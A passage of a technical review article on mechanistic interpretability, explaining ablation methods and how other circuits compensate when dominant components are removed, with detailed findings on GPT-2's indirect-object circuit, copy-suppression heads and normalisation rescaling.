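# What happens to other circuits when a dominant circuit is ablated in a trained neural network

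## What does it mean to remove a dominant circuit from a trained network?

A trained neural network often contains more than one group of components that could produce a given output. To learn what one group does, researchers usually switch it off and observe how the network's behaviour changes. Sometimes the behaviour collapses, as expected, but quite often it barely changes, because other components now add more to the output or subtract less from it. These experiments are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside a network from its weights and its activations (the values its components compute on a particular input). Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results.

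Much of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack as a set of components that all read from and add to one running sum, the residual stream. Most layers have two parts. The attention part has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, is a bank of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network rescales the sum to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax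 function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Every component adds its output to a shared sum, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, and guessed that they clear space for later layers. This cancelling matters a lot when someone removes the component whose output was being cancelled.

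### Circuits, dominant and suppressed

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, which is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The circuit completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of them, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper measures success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The paper traces most of this behaviour to 26 heads, some of which detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining one to the output.

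A dominant circuit is the one that accounts for most of a behaviour in the intact network. A suppressed circuit is one that the network has also learned, but that is either nearly inactive or active but outweighed while the dominant circuit is present.

### Ablation

To ablate a component is to replace its output with another value while the network runs, without changing any weights. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component inside a network. Later layers may depend on a component's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so the replacement kept the information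 that a name belongs in this place but lost which name it was. Resample ablation, the third common method, uses the component's actual output on a different input.

Resampling tends to keep the network closer to states it could reach on real text, but it tests only the effect of what differs between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of replacing activations from a prompt about Angela Merkel's country with activations from a prompt about Joe Biden's. This reveals components that distinguish the two people. It misses a component that signals that the answer should be a country, because that component does the same thing on both prompts.

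The measured damage from removing a component depends on what replaces its output. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may resemble the component's output on some other input or conflict with what the rest of the network has computed. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that least harms the model's predictions. On the name task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP layer, this constant caused 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. All four methods completely remove the component's information about the input, so the excess damage must come from spoofing. This constant has a drawback for studying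 compensation, because it is chosen to work best with the rest of the network and may not be neutral.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) quantify the same worry in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose a neuron that helps a model judge statements has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on a false twin of that statement. On their scale, the true value is a dose of +1, the false value is −1, and the midpoint, 3, is 0, where the neuron favours neither verdict. Setting the neuron's activation to zero is then a dose of −1.5. An experimenter who does this to remove the neuron's evidence instead gives the network stronger evidence of falsity than the false statement does. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, while the dose from resampling depends on which input supplies the replacement activation. With all three methods, the dose depends on the data and differs between pairs of statements.

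These differences can change an experiment's result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines a transformer that researchers compiled from a small program, so its correct circuit was known in advance. One connection in the circuit only passes on the positions of the tokens. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, because positions are the same in the original input and the input that supplies the replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits extracted from one band of inputs did slightly better on that band than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. A description of an ablation experiment is therefore incomplete unless it states what replaced the removed activations.

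### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Additivity makes it simple to measure what a component contributes. If the final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, and the normalisation factor is held at its value for a given run, then a token's logit is also a sum, with one term for each component plus a constant. A component's term is its direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit, excluding any influence it has through later components.

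An ablation measures a component's total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines total and direct effects as interventions on the network's computation. The total effect is the change in the logit after replacing the component's output and letting every later component recompute. The direct effect is the change after replacing the same output but holding all other components at their values from the intact run. The difference between the two effects measures how the rest of the network responds.

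Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn that gap into a formula:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it takes this direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so other parts of the network have made up three fifths of the loss. If nothing later depends on the head, the logit falls by the full 0.5 and self-repair is zero. Self-repair can also be negative for a head that helped the answer, which means that later components did worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair.

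The formula measures less than the name "self-repair" suggests. It gives a remainder, the sum of every change in later components' direct effects plus any change in the final normalisation. A positive value could come from one head taking over, a hundred neurons each shifting slightly, or the rescaling of a smaller residual stream. The formula also reveals little about early components, because it measures repair only against the direct effect lost. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, although ablating them had large total effects, because these layers influence the output through other components.

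### Three things "expand" could mean

McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the many-headed monster of Greek myth because, when one set of heads is cut off, "other heads grow in importance". The question of whether a suppressed circuit expands when the dominant one is removed can be read in three ways, and the answers can differ within the same experiment.

On one reading, another circuit's contribution grows, meaning that its direct effect on the answer is larger when the dominant circuit is ablated than in the intact network. This includes a rise from a negative effect to zero.

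Another reading concerns causal importance, or how much worse the output would get if the suppressed circuit were removed as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by ablating a candidate component in the intact network and again after the primary components have been removed, then subtracting the size of the first effect from the second. A positive score means that the candidate matters more after the removal, and a negative score means that it matters less. Gong and colleagues also prove that both measurements are sometimes necessary. They construct a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component that have the same activation and gradient in the intact network, where ablating either one has no effect. No score that examines components one at a time in the intact network can distinguish the two, even though the backup carries the behaviour once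 the primary components are removed and the irrelevant component still does nothing.

The last reading is the everyday one, in which the circuit itself grows. Its weights change, its connections strengthen, and it may gain new components. This cannot happen while the weights are frozen. An ablation overwrites an activation during a run but doesn't change the weights, so restoring the original activation restores the original computation exactly. Only training updates the weights, and whether suppressed circuits grow under further training is a separate question with its own evidence.

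Ablating a component can change a later head's contribution even though the head's weights stay the same. Those weights fix a function from the residual stream to an output, and the ablation changes the residual stream that the head reads, so the function returns a different value. Only components downstream of the ablated one can change their output in this way. Two heads in the same layer run in parallel, so ablating one does not affect the other's output.

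### Four relations between two circuits

The effect of ablating a dominant circuit, A, on another circuit, B, depends on how the two are related. Four kinds of relation cover most of what researchers have proposed.

Two circuits, A and B, may be additive, meaning that both support the same answer and B writes the same amount whether or not A is there. If A adds 3 to the correct answer's lead and B adds 2, removing A cuts the lead from 5 to 2, and self-repair is zero. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily write to separate parts of the residual stream and never interact. The model may well still give the correct answer if a lead of 2 is enough to win, so a surviving behaviour doesn't prove that anything compensated. In practice, even additive circuits share the final normalisation. Removing A tends to shrink the residual stream, and the rescaling then slightly magnifies what is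 left.

B may be a backup, writing little while A is present and more once A is gone. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either input suffices for the output. Wang and colleagues introduced the term "backup" when they found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the usual name-copying heads are knocked out.

An eraser reads what A wrote and cancels part of it. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If the early component is zeroed, the later one may have nothing left to cancel, so the output falls by 0.3x instead of the x that the direct effect would predict. They call this loss of cancelling anti-erasure. Some heads in GPT-2 small behave much like the later component. On the name task, they normally attend to the right name and lower its logit.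 *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that these heads attended about equally to both names after researchers replaced the input they receive from the name-copying heads. The difference in attention was 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other.

Finally, B may compete with A by supporting a different answer. An idiom such as "kick the bucket" has a figurative reading and a literal one, and a model may compute both. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) scores each reading by adding up the probabilities of the next tokens that fit it, and compares the scores before and after swapping activations inside the model. Both readings need to be scored because the winning answer can change even when B does not. If A adds 3 to the figurative answer and B adds 2 to the literal one, removing A makes the literal answer win, although B still adds only 2. Because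 probabilities must sum to one, the literal continuations also gain some probability when the figurative ones lose it, even if the literal logits have not changed. A higher literal score after an intervention therefore does not by itself show that the literal circuit is contributing more.

### The same numbers from a backup and from an eraser

Rivals and additive circuits are recognisable in principle from the separate logits, but backups and erasers are much harder to tell apart. An invented example shows why. The numbers in the example are contributions to the logit of the correct answer, with the normalisation factor held fixed.

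| | Backup: intact | Backup: A removed | Eraser: intact | Eraser: A removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B writes | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| The rest writes | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Output | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 2.4 |

In both cases, the output falls from 3 to 2.4, a change of −0.6, while A's direct effect changes by −3. Self-repair is therefore −0.6 − (−3) = 2.4, which equals the rise in B's contribution. But only the backup takes over A's function. The eraser just stops subtracting, and the remaining output comes from the rest of the network, which was already contributing 2.4 before the removal.

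Measuring B's direct effect in the intact network would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0 for the backup and −2.4 for the eraser. Measuring causal importance would also distinguish them, because ablating A increases it for the backup and decreases it for the eraser. Removing the backup has no effect while A is present but lowers the output by 2.4 once A is gone. Removing the eraser raises the output from 3 to 5.4 in the intact network but has no effect once A is gone. Ablating A therefore increases the eraser's contribution from −2.4 to 0 while reducing its causal importance to zero, so whether the eraser "expanded" depends on which measure is used.

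Real networks seem to mix the two. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They zeroed ten heads that copy the answer from earlier in the prompt, and the network made up 0.97 logits of the loss. Known suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this by subtracting less. All other heads and MLP layers together contributed a net 0.51, and the final normalisation contributed the small remainder. Gupta and colleagues call the 0.51 the backup response, but it would also include the effect of an MLP neuron that had been erasing the signal and now erases less.

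The sign of B's contribution does not settle whether B switches on when A is removed or responds to A all along. In the eraser case, B's output could follow the rule −0.8 × A, which gives −2.4 when A writes 3 and 0 when A writes nothing. In the backup case, the rule could be 2.4 − 0.8 × A, which gives 0 and then 2.4. Only the constant differs between the two rules. Under the second rule, the backup never switches on. It always responds to A, and in the intact network that response happens to cancel the rest of its output. But a true switch, silent until A fails and then writing 2.4, would produce the same two values. Ahmad and colleagues object to earlier studies of self-repair because a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the change in its input.

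## What did other heads do when GPT-2's name-copying heads were removed?

Wang and colleagues first documented self-repair in 2022, when they came across it while mapping the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the name task described above. *Copy Suppression* explained part of it a year later. Both studies cover one small model and one narrow type of sentence, but together they trace, head by head, how the model responds to a single ablation.

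The task's full name is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "Mary" is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and "John" is the subject. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. To succeed, the model has to prefer the name that has occurred only once.

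### How the circuit picks the name

An attention head spreads a fixed amount of attention over the current position and earlier ones, and writes information from the positions it attends to into the residual stream at the current position. A vector called the query helps determine where the attention goes. The head computes its query from the residual stream, so anything that earlier heads write there can redirect its attention. Much of the compensation in this circuit happens through such changes to the query.

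The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The table lists the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues identified. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and the last layer is layer 11.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
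| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
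| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Matter mainly after the name movers' removal |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) send two signals, one about the position of the first "John" and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues tested these signals by swapping in outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position signal changed the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.55 to −0.99, and reversing both signals changed it to −3.16. With both reversed, "John" had almost as large a lead as "Mary" had originally, and no later head corrected the error.

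The name movers copy names. On average, 0.59 of their attention went to the right name. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to. When the same test was run with the sign of the output reversed, the name was in the top five in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

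### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues developed a technique called path patching to find the heads that write the answer. They ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names and saved one head's output. They then ran the original sentence with that head's output replaced by the saved one and every other attention head fixed at its original value. The change in the logit difference measures the head's effect that doesn't pass through other heads. This is slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier, because it includes effects that pass through the MLP layers.

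Every group in the circuit had several heads, so the researchers checked whether they had missed any name movers by mean-ablating all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these heads had the largest positive effects on the output.

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the ablated model. Heads that had made a small positive contribution were now the main contributors, and some S-inhibition heads also contributed positively. The two negative heads subtracted less than before, and head 10.7 even helped the right answer. The researchers named eight of the positive contributors backup name movers, choosing those that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. They described this choice as arbitrary.

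In the intact model, four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, while 11.2 favoured "John". The last, 9.7, attended to the second "John" and pushed the model's output away from that name.

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be backups in the strict sense. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so ablating these name movers does not change their output. Ahmad and colleagues left them out of their measurements on this circuit because intervening on 9.6 and 9.9 cannot affect them. If the measured contribution of 9.0 and 9.7 rose after the ablation, the rise must have come from later MLP layers or the final normalisation. In the terms used earlier, these two heads are closer to additive components than to backups.

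A further test suggests that most of the backups helped produce the right name once the name movers were gone. Wang and colleagues isolated the 26-head circuit by mean-ablating all other heads, then removed parts of it cumulatively. Without the three name movers, the isolated circuit still favoured the right name by 2.11. Removing 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 in turn reduced this to 0.81. Removing 11.2, which had favoured "John" in the intact model, caused the largest single drop, 0.42. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, so it only roughly indicates that head's importance.

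In the same test, removing head 9.6 with 9.9 and 10.0 already gone raised the lead from 1.91 to 2.11, a case of overcompensation. This ablation alone would make 9.6 look slightly harmful, even though it is one of the three heads that normally copy the answer.

Compensation was much weaker earlier in the circuit. Removing the four S-inhibition heads from the isolated circuit left a lead of only 0.24, and Wang and colleagues got similar results when they removed whole groups of heads from the full model. The backups presumably need the same steering signals as the name movers, so they cannot replace the heads that supply those signals. The redundancy was in the copying step rather than the whole circuit.

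This redundancy is easy to miss in the intact model. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. On its own, it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit fell short by 0.46. But removing groups of heads damaged the smaller circuit far more than the full model, so it was a poor predictor of what ablation would do. The 26-head circuit did better on this test but was still incomplete. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the 26-head circuit and the full model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

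### Why the negative heads subtracted less

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general role, which they call copy suppression.

The paper's example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared in the prompt. This prediction affects head 10.7's query through the residual stream, so the head attends back to the earlier "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", making "war" the top prediction. Without head 10.7, the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

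Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier heads have copied, whether or not that word is correct. On the name task, this lowers the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", but across ordinary text it reduces the model's average error.

*Copy Suppression* supports this account with evidence from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. In a simplified calculation where the residual stream predicts one token, the head attends most to that token in 95.7% of cases. The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over web text, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's prediction error.

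Copy suppression explains why the negative heads subtract less after the ablation. Without the name movers, the residual stream contains a much weaker prediction of "Mary". The negative heads then no longer favour "Mary" in their attention, as the earlier attention figures show, and they stop lowering its logit relative to "John". This effect, called anti-erasure, requires no reserve function, because the heads perform the same operation on a different input.

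This does not fully explain why head 10.7 helped the right answer in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If the suppression simply stopped, the head's effect should go to about zero. A head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to can favour "Mary" only by lowering "John" more, or by influencing later MLP layers, whose effect is also included in path patching measurements.

The negative heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 lowers a prediction, 11.10 has less left to suppress, so 11.10 suppresses more if 10.7 is removed. In Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit, the lead was 3.27 without 10.7 and 4.07 without either head, so 11.10 was still reducing it by 0.80. *Copy Suppression* found the same relation on web text, where up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on prediction error ran through 11.10. Self-repair therefore does not always protect the right answer, since here one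 head makes up for another's lost suppression of it.

### Release and takeover in the same ablation

To find out how much of the compensation came from the negative heads, *Copy Suppression* compares each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the name movers' ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. A head's share of the self-repair is its own change divided by the sum of the changes:

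share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. Like the self-repair formula given earlier, this formula treats a loss of opposition and a gain in support as equivalent. The other 61% is the net change in everything else the researchers measured. It includes the backups but doesn't cleanly measure how much they took over, because decreases in some heads may have partly cancelled larger increases in others.

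When a name mover copies "Mary", the negative heads attend more to "Mary", while the backup heads attend less. The researchers found this by combining two matrices from the model's weights for 141 names, one that determines what a name mover writes and one that determines what a later head attends to. Since the backups raise the logit of the names they attend to, the name movers in effect suppress the backups' copying. Removing the name movers lets the backups attend to "Mary" again, and they begin to copy the name.

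In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the negative heads oppose "Mary" more and the backup heads support it less. Removing that output therefore weakened the suppression of "Mary" and led the backups to take over some of the lost work. Both changes raised the logit difference, so the backups replaced less of the name movers' work than the 5% net fall in the logit difference suggests.

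Most backup heads seem to respond to something in the name movers' output other than the "Mary" direction, which is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit for "Mary". *Copy Suppression* tested this by passing the change in the name movers' output to the later heads' queries with the "Mary" direction removed. This made little difference to most backup heads. The study did not identify what they respond to instead. The result counts against the idea that the backups detect whether the answer is already present and activate when it is missing.

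The "Mary" direction matters more for the negative heads, but it is only part of the signal for them too. When researchers broke down what draws head 10.7's attention to "Mary" rather than "John", the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than this direction. On web text, 25% of the head's effect remained when only the direction of each candidate word determined how much attention that word received. This rose to 61% when the researchers also included the directions of related words and fitted an adjustment for each token. Researchers therefore understand what the negative heads do better than they understand the exact signal that controls them.

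### Are the backup heads really spares?

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero and so trains a network to tolerate missing parts. *Copy Suppression* found weaker forms of copy suppression in the Pythia language models, which were trained without dropout, so at least the release from suppression does not seem to need dropout.

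Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads moving names in the intact model on more general text, which is a more direct reason to doubt that the backups are dedicated spares. They describe instances of this and do not say how often it happens, so the backups could still copy names less overall than the name movers do. But heads that already copy names in some contexts may be backups only in relation to this particular task.

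Wang and colleagues also gave the intact model sequences of random tokens that repeated halfway through, so that it could predict the second half by copying from the first. Most of the backup heads, most of the name movers and most of the negative heads appeared to affect the logit of the correct next token, with the negative heads lowering it. These heads seem to belong to a broader system for predicting words from earlier context, and the model uses part of that system for the name task.

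Rushing and Nanda also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names, so they can do this from the same information. The swap is equivalent to ablating every attention head and MLP layer in between, including the name movers, so the result doesn't show what normally prevents the backup heads from copying names.

They tentatively suggest that an earlier component writes a signal that a name needs copying, and the name movers act on the signal and then clear it. If the name movers are missing, the signal remains and later heads act on it. This fits the finding that the name movers' output turns the backups' attention away from the name. But layer order cannot fully explain which heads are name movers and which are backups. Name mover 10.0 is in the same layer as four of the backups, and backups 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same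 layer as the other two name movers.

*ObserverBench* (2026) later reproduced the backup behaviour by mean-ablating whole groups of heads. Despite their name, backup heads can be somewhat active even before the ablation. Gong and colleagues found that head 10.6 contributed 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after they removed the name movers.

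## How general is the compensation, and what produces it?

The compensation in GPT-2 small could be an unusual case, since the model is small, its design includes dropout, and the name task covers only one kind of sentence. In later studies, McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a model more than fifty times larger, and Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models running on ordinary text. Both studies found compensation, though it usually restored only part of what was lost. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the compensation to the final normalisation, which can restore some of a lost logit even if the outputs of all later heads and neurons are unchanged.

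### Removing whole attention layers

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without any form of dropout. Their prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt names a subject and a relation but leaves out the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". The researchers measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. They used resample ablation and averaged over 15 alternative prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

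For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a drop at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation may also break later layers that rely on the missing output. To find out why the drop was smaller, the researchers recomputed every layer's direct effect in the ablated network. In one example, they removed attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the top token's logit substantially more than before. The other attention layers contributed almost exactly as much as they had in the intact network. Several later MLP layers lowered the logit less than they had before the ablation.

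GPT-2 small shows the same two responses, a takeover by later attention and a release from suppression. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so neither response requires it, although dropout might strengthen them in models that use it.

The steady contributions of the other attention layers show only that these layers added the same amount to one logit before and after the ablation. A layer could compute something quite different after the ablation and still add that amount. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether layer 20 restored only the lost logit or also the information that later layers would have taken from layer 18.

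The researchers called these examples largely anecdotal, then ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the removed layer. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For every attention layer past layer 13, a line fitted to the two quantities had a slope below one, so the network recovered only part of the loss on average.

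The relation was tightest at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in the size of the response. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss it recovered. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less. Later attention mattered more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. The most regular compensation in the study was therefore a reduction in erasure, which fits poorly with the image of a Hydra growing new heads.

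The relation broke down at both ends of the network. Very late layers have few layers after them that could respond. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, so a weak relation there doesn't show whether other components could replace what those layers do.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one head at a time from Pythia-1B while it processed a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. They again used resample ablation and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They ran similar experiments on smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B, using fewer tokens for some.

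Most heads contribute noticeably to the answer on only a small share of tokens, so for each head the researchers kept the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Their averages describe what happens when a head is missing where it normally contributes most.

For many late heads in every model family, later parts of the network partly compensated for the head's ablation on these tokens. The amount of compensation varied between heads, even within a layer. On average, the correct token's logit still fell by a small but noticeable amount.

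Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads had clear self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For the other two, the direct effect barely predicted how much ablating the head changed the logit, although one of them had large direct effects. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the correct token had a higher logit than in the intact model.

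McGrath and colleagues found a similarly weak relation in many layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing an entire layer was too drastic and that removing single heads would give cleaner results, but it did not. They concluded that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70% recovery for every late head, fits the data. They also concluded that a single mechanism is unlikely, which Ahmad and colleagues dispute.

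Some of the heads whose effect was partly restored after ablation were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In that model, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads. The normalisation, rather than other heads or neurons, must therefore have restored part of their effect.

### How rescaling restores part of a logit

Before the network computes its logits, the normalisation step divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's norm. If an ablation reduces that norm, the network divides by a smaller factor, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

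Rushing and Nanda derive the effect for a head whose output reaches only the final residual stream, so that no other component can respond to its removal. The logit of the correct token is the stream's component along that token's output direction, divided by S. The ablation changes the numerator by the head's lost contribution and the denominator from S to S′. If the direct effect is still measured with the original S, the new logit is

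new logit = (S/S′) × (logit + change in direct effect)

Subtracting the old logit gives their formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head directly contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.29, even though no later component has changed its output. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, which is 30 times the head's contribution.

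The same arithmetic can produce overshoot. With these values, removing the head raises the logit whenever the head had supplied less than about 0.29. Rescaling alone could therefore explain some cases in which a model seems to do better without a useful head.

Rescaling multiplies every logit, measured relative to the average logit, by the same factor. This can bring a logit back toward its original value, but it cannot change which token ranks first. If the ablation has already put a wrong token ahead, rescaling increases that token's lead.

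Why should removing a head shorten the stream? Write the head's output as a and the rest of the stream as b. The squared length of the whole is then

|a + b|² = |a|² + 2a·b + |b|²

If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common when a head has a high direct effect, because other components are probably promoting the same token. Zero ablation removes both the length of the head's output and the extra length that comes from its alignment with the rest of the stream. Resampling substitutes an output that has some length but is unlikely to align with the rest of the stream, so zero ablation should shrink the stream more.

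Among the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M mattered most, the factor shrank on 90.66% under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating a head in the last layer of the same model could raise the correct logit even on tokens where the head had been supporting it. For one head in GPT-2 small, however, all three methods changed the factor by similar amounts.

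The share of self-repair that comes from rescaling is hard to reduce to one number. For each head, Rushing and Nanda measured the repair from rescaling as a percentage of the head's direct effect on each of its top 2% of tokens, capped each percentage between 0 and 100, and averaged them. The average was around 30% across many layers, which they treat as a sign that the mechanism matters and not as a precise estimate. Without the filter and the caps, the averages take extreme values, because the ratio becomes very large in magnitude when a direct effect is close to zero. The caps also distort the average, since 30% could also arise if rescaling restored the whole loss on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest.

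The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe it as a share of the self-repair. The two can differ a lot. Suppose ablating a head removes 1 logit of direct effect and the network restores 0.6, 0.3 of it through rescaling. Rescaling then restores 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair.

Later studies found a smaller role for rescaling. When Gupta and colleagues removed name-copying heads from six Pythia models, rescaling restored between 1% and 15% of the lost direct effect. In four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling.

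Part of this disagreement probably arises because the studies used different measures. Both later studies measured the lead of one answer over another, which is usually much smaller than a logit. The Pythia models' lead on the name task was about 4 to 5 logits. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.08 to 0.10 to a lead of that size, compared with 0.30 to a logit of 15. Ahmad and colleagues also altered only one or two neurons, which presumably changes the length of the stream less than removing a head does.

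Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in a head's calculated direct effect when the normalisation factor is held fixed. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small, let the factor adjust, and compared the result with the usual fixed-factor calculation. The average absolute difference was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Because the differences are absolute, this figure also counts cases where rescaling deepened the loss. It confirms that the factor matters for single heads but does not show how often it compensates.

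The same researchers replaced the variable factor with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2, one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the models as they went. Prediction error on a filtered version of The Pile rose only slightly, by at most 0.1 over the best comparison model. In these modified models the two calculations agree exactly, and rescaling cannot compensate for anything. Repeating the ablation experiments on them would show how much self-repair remains, though fine-tuning may itself have changed how the components interact.

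### Neurons that erase less

McGrath and colleagues had found that MLP layers erase less after an ablation. An MLP layer's output is the sum of contributions from thousands of neurons, so each neuron has its own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda used this to ask which neurons account for the change, and whether single neurons act as erasers, like the component in their example above that outputs −0.7x in response to +x.

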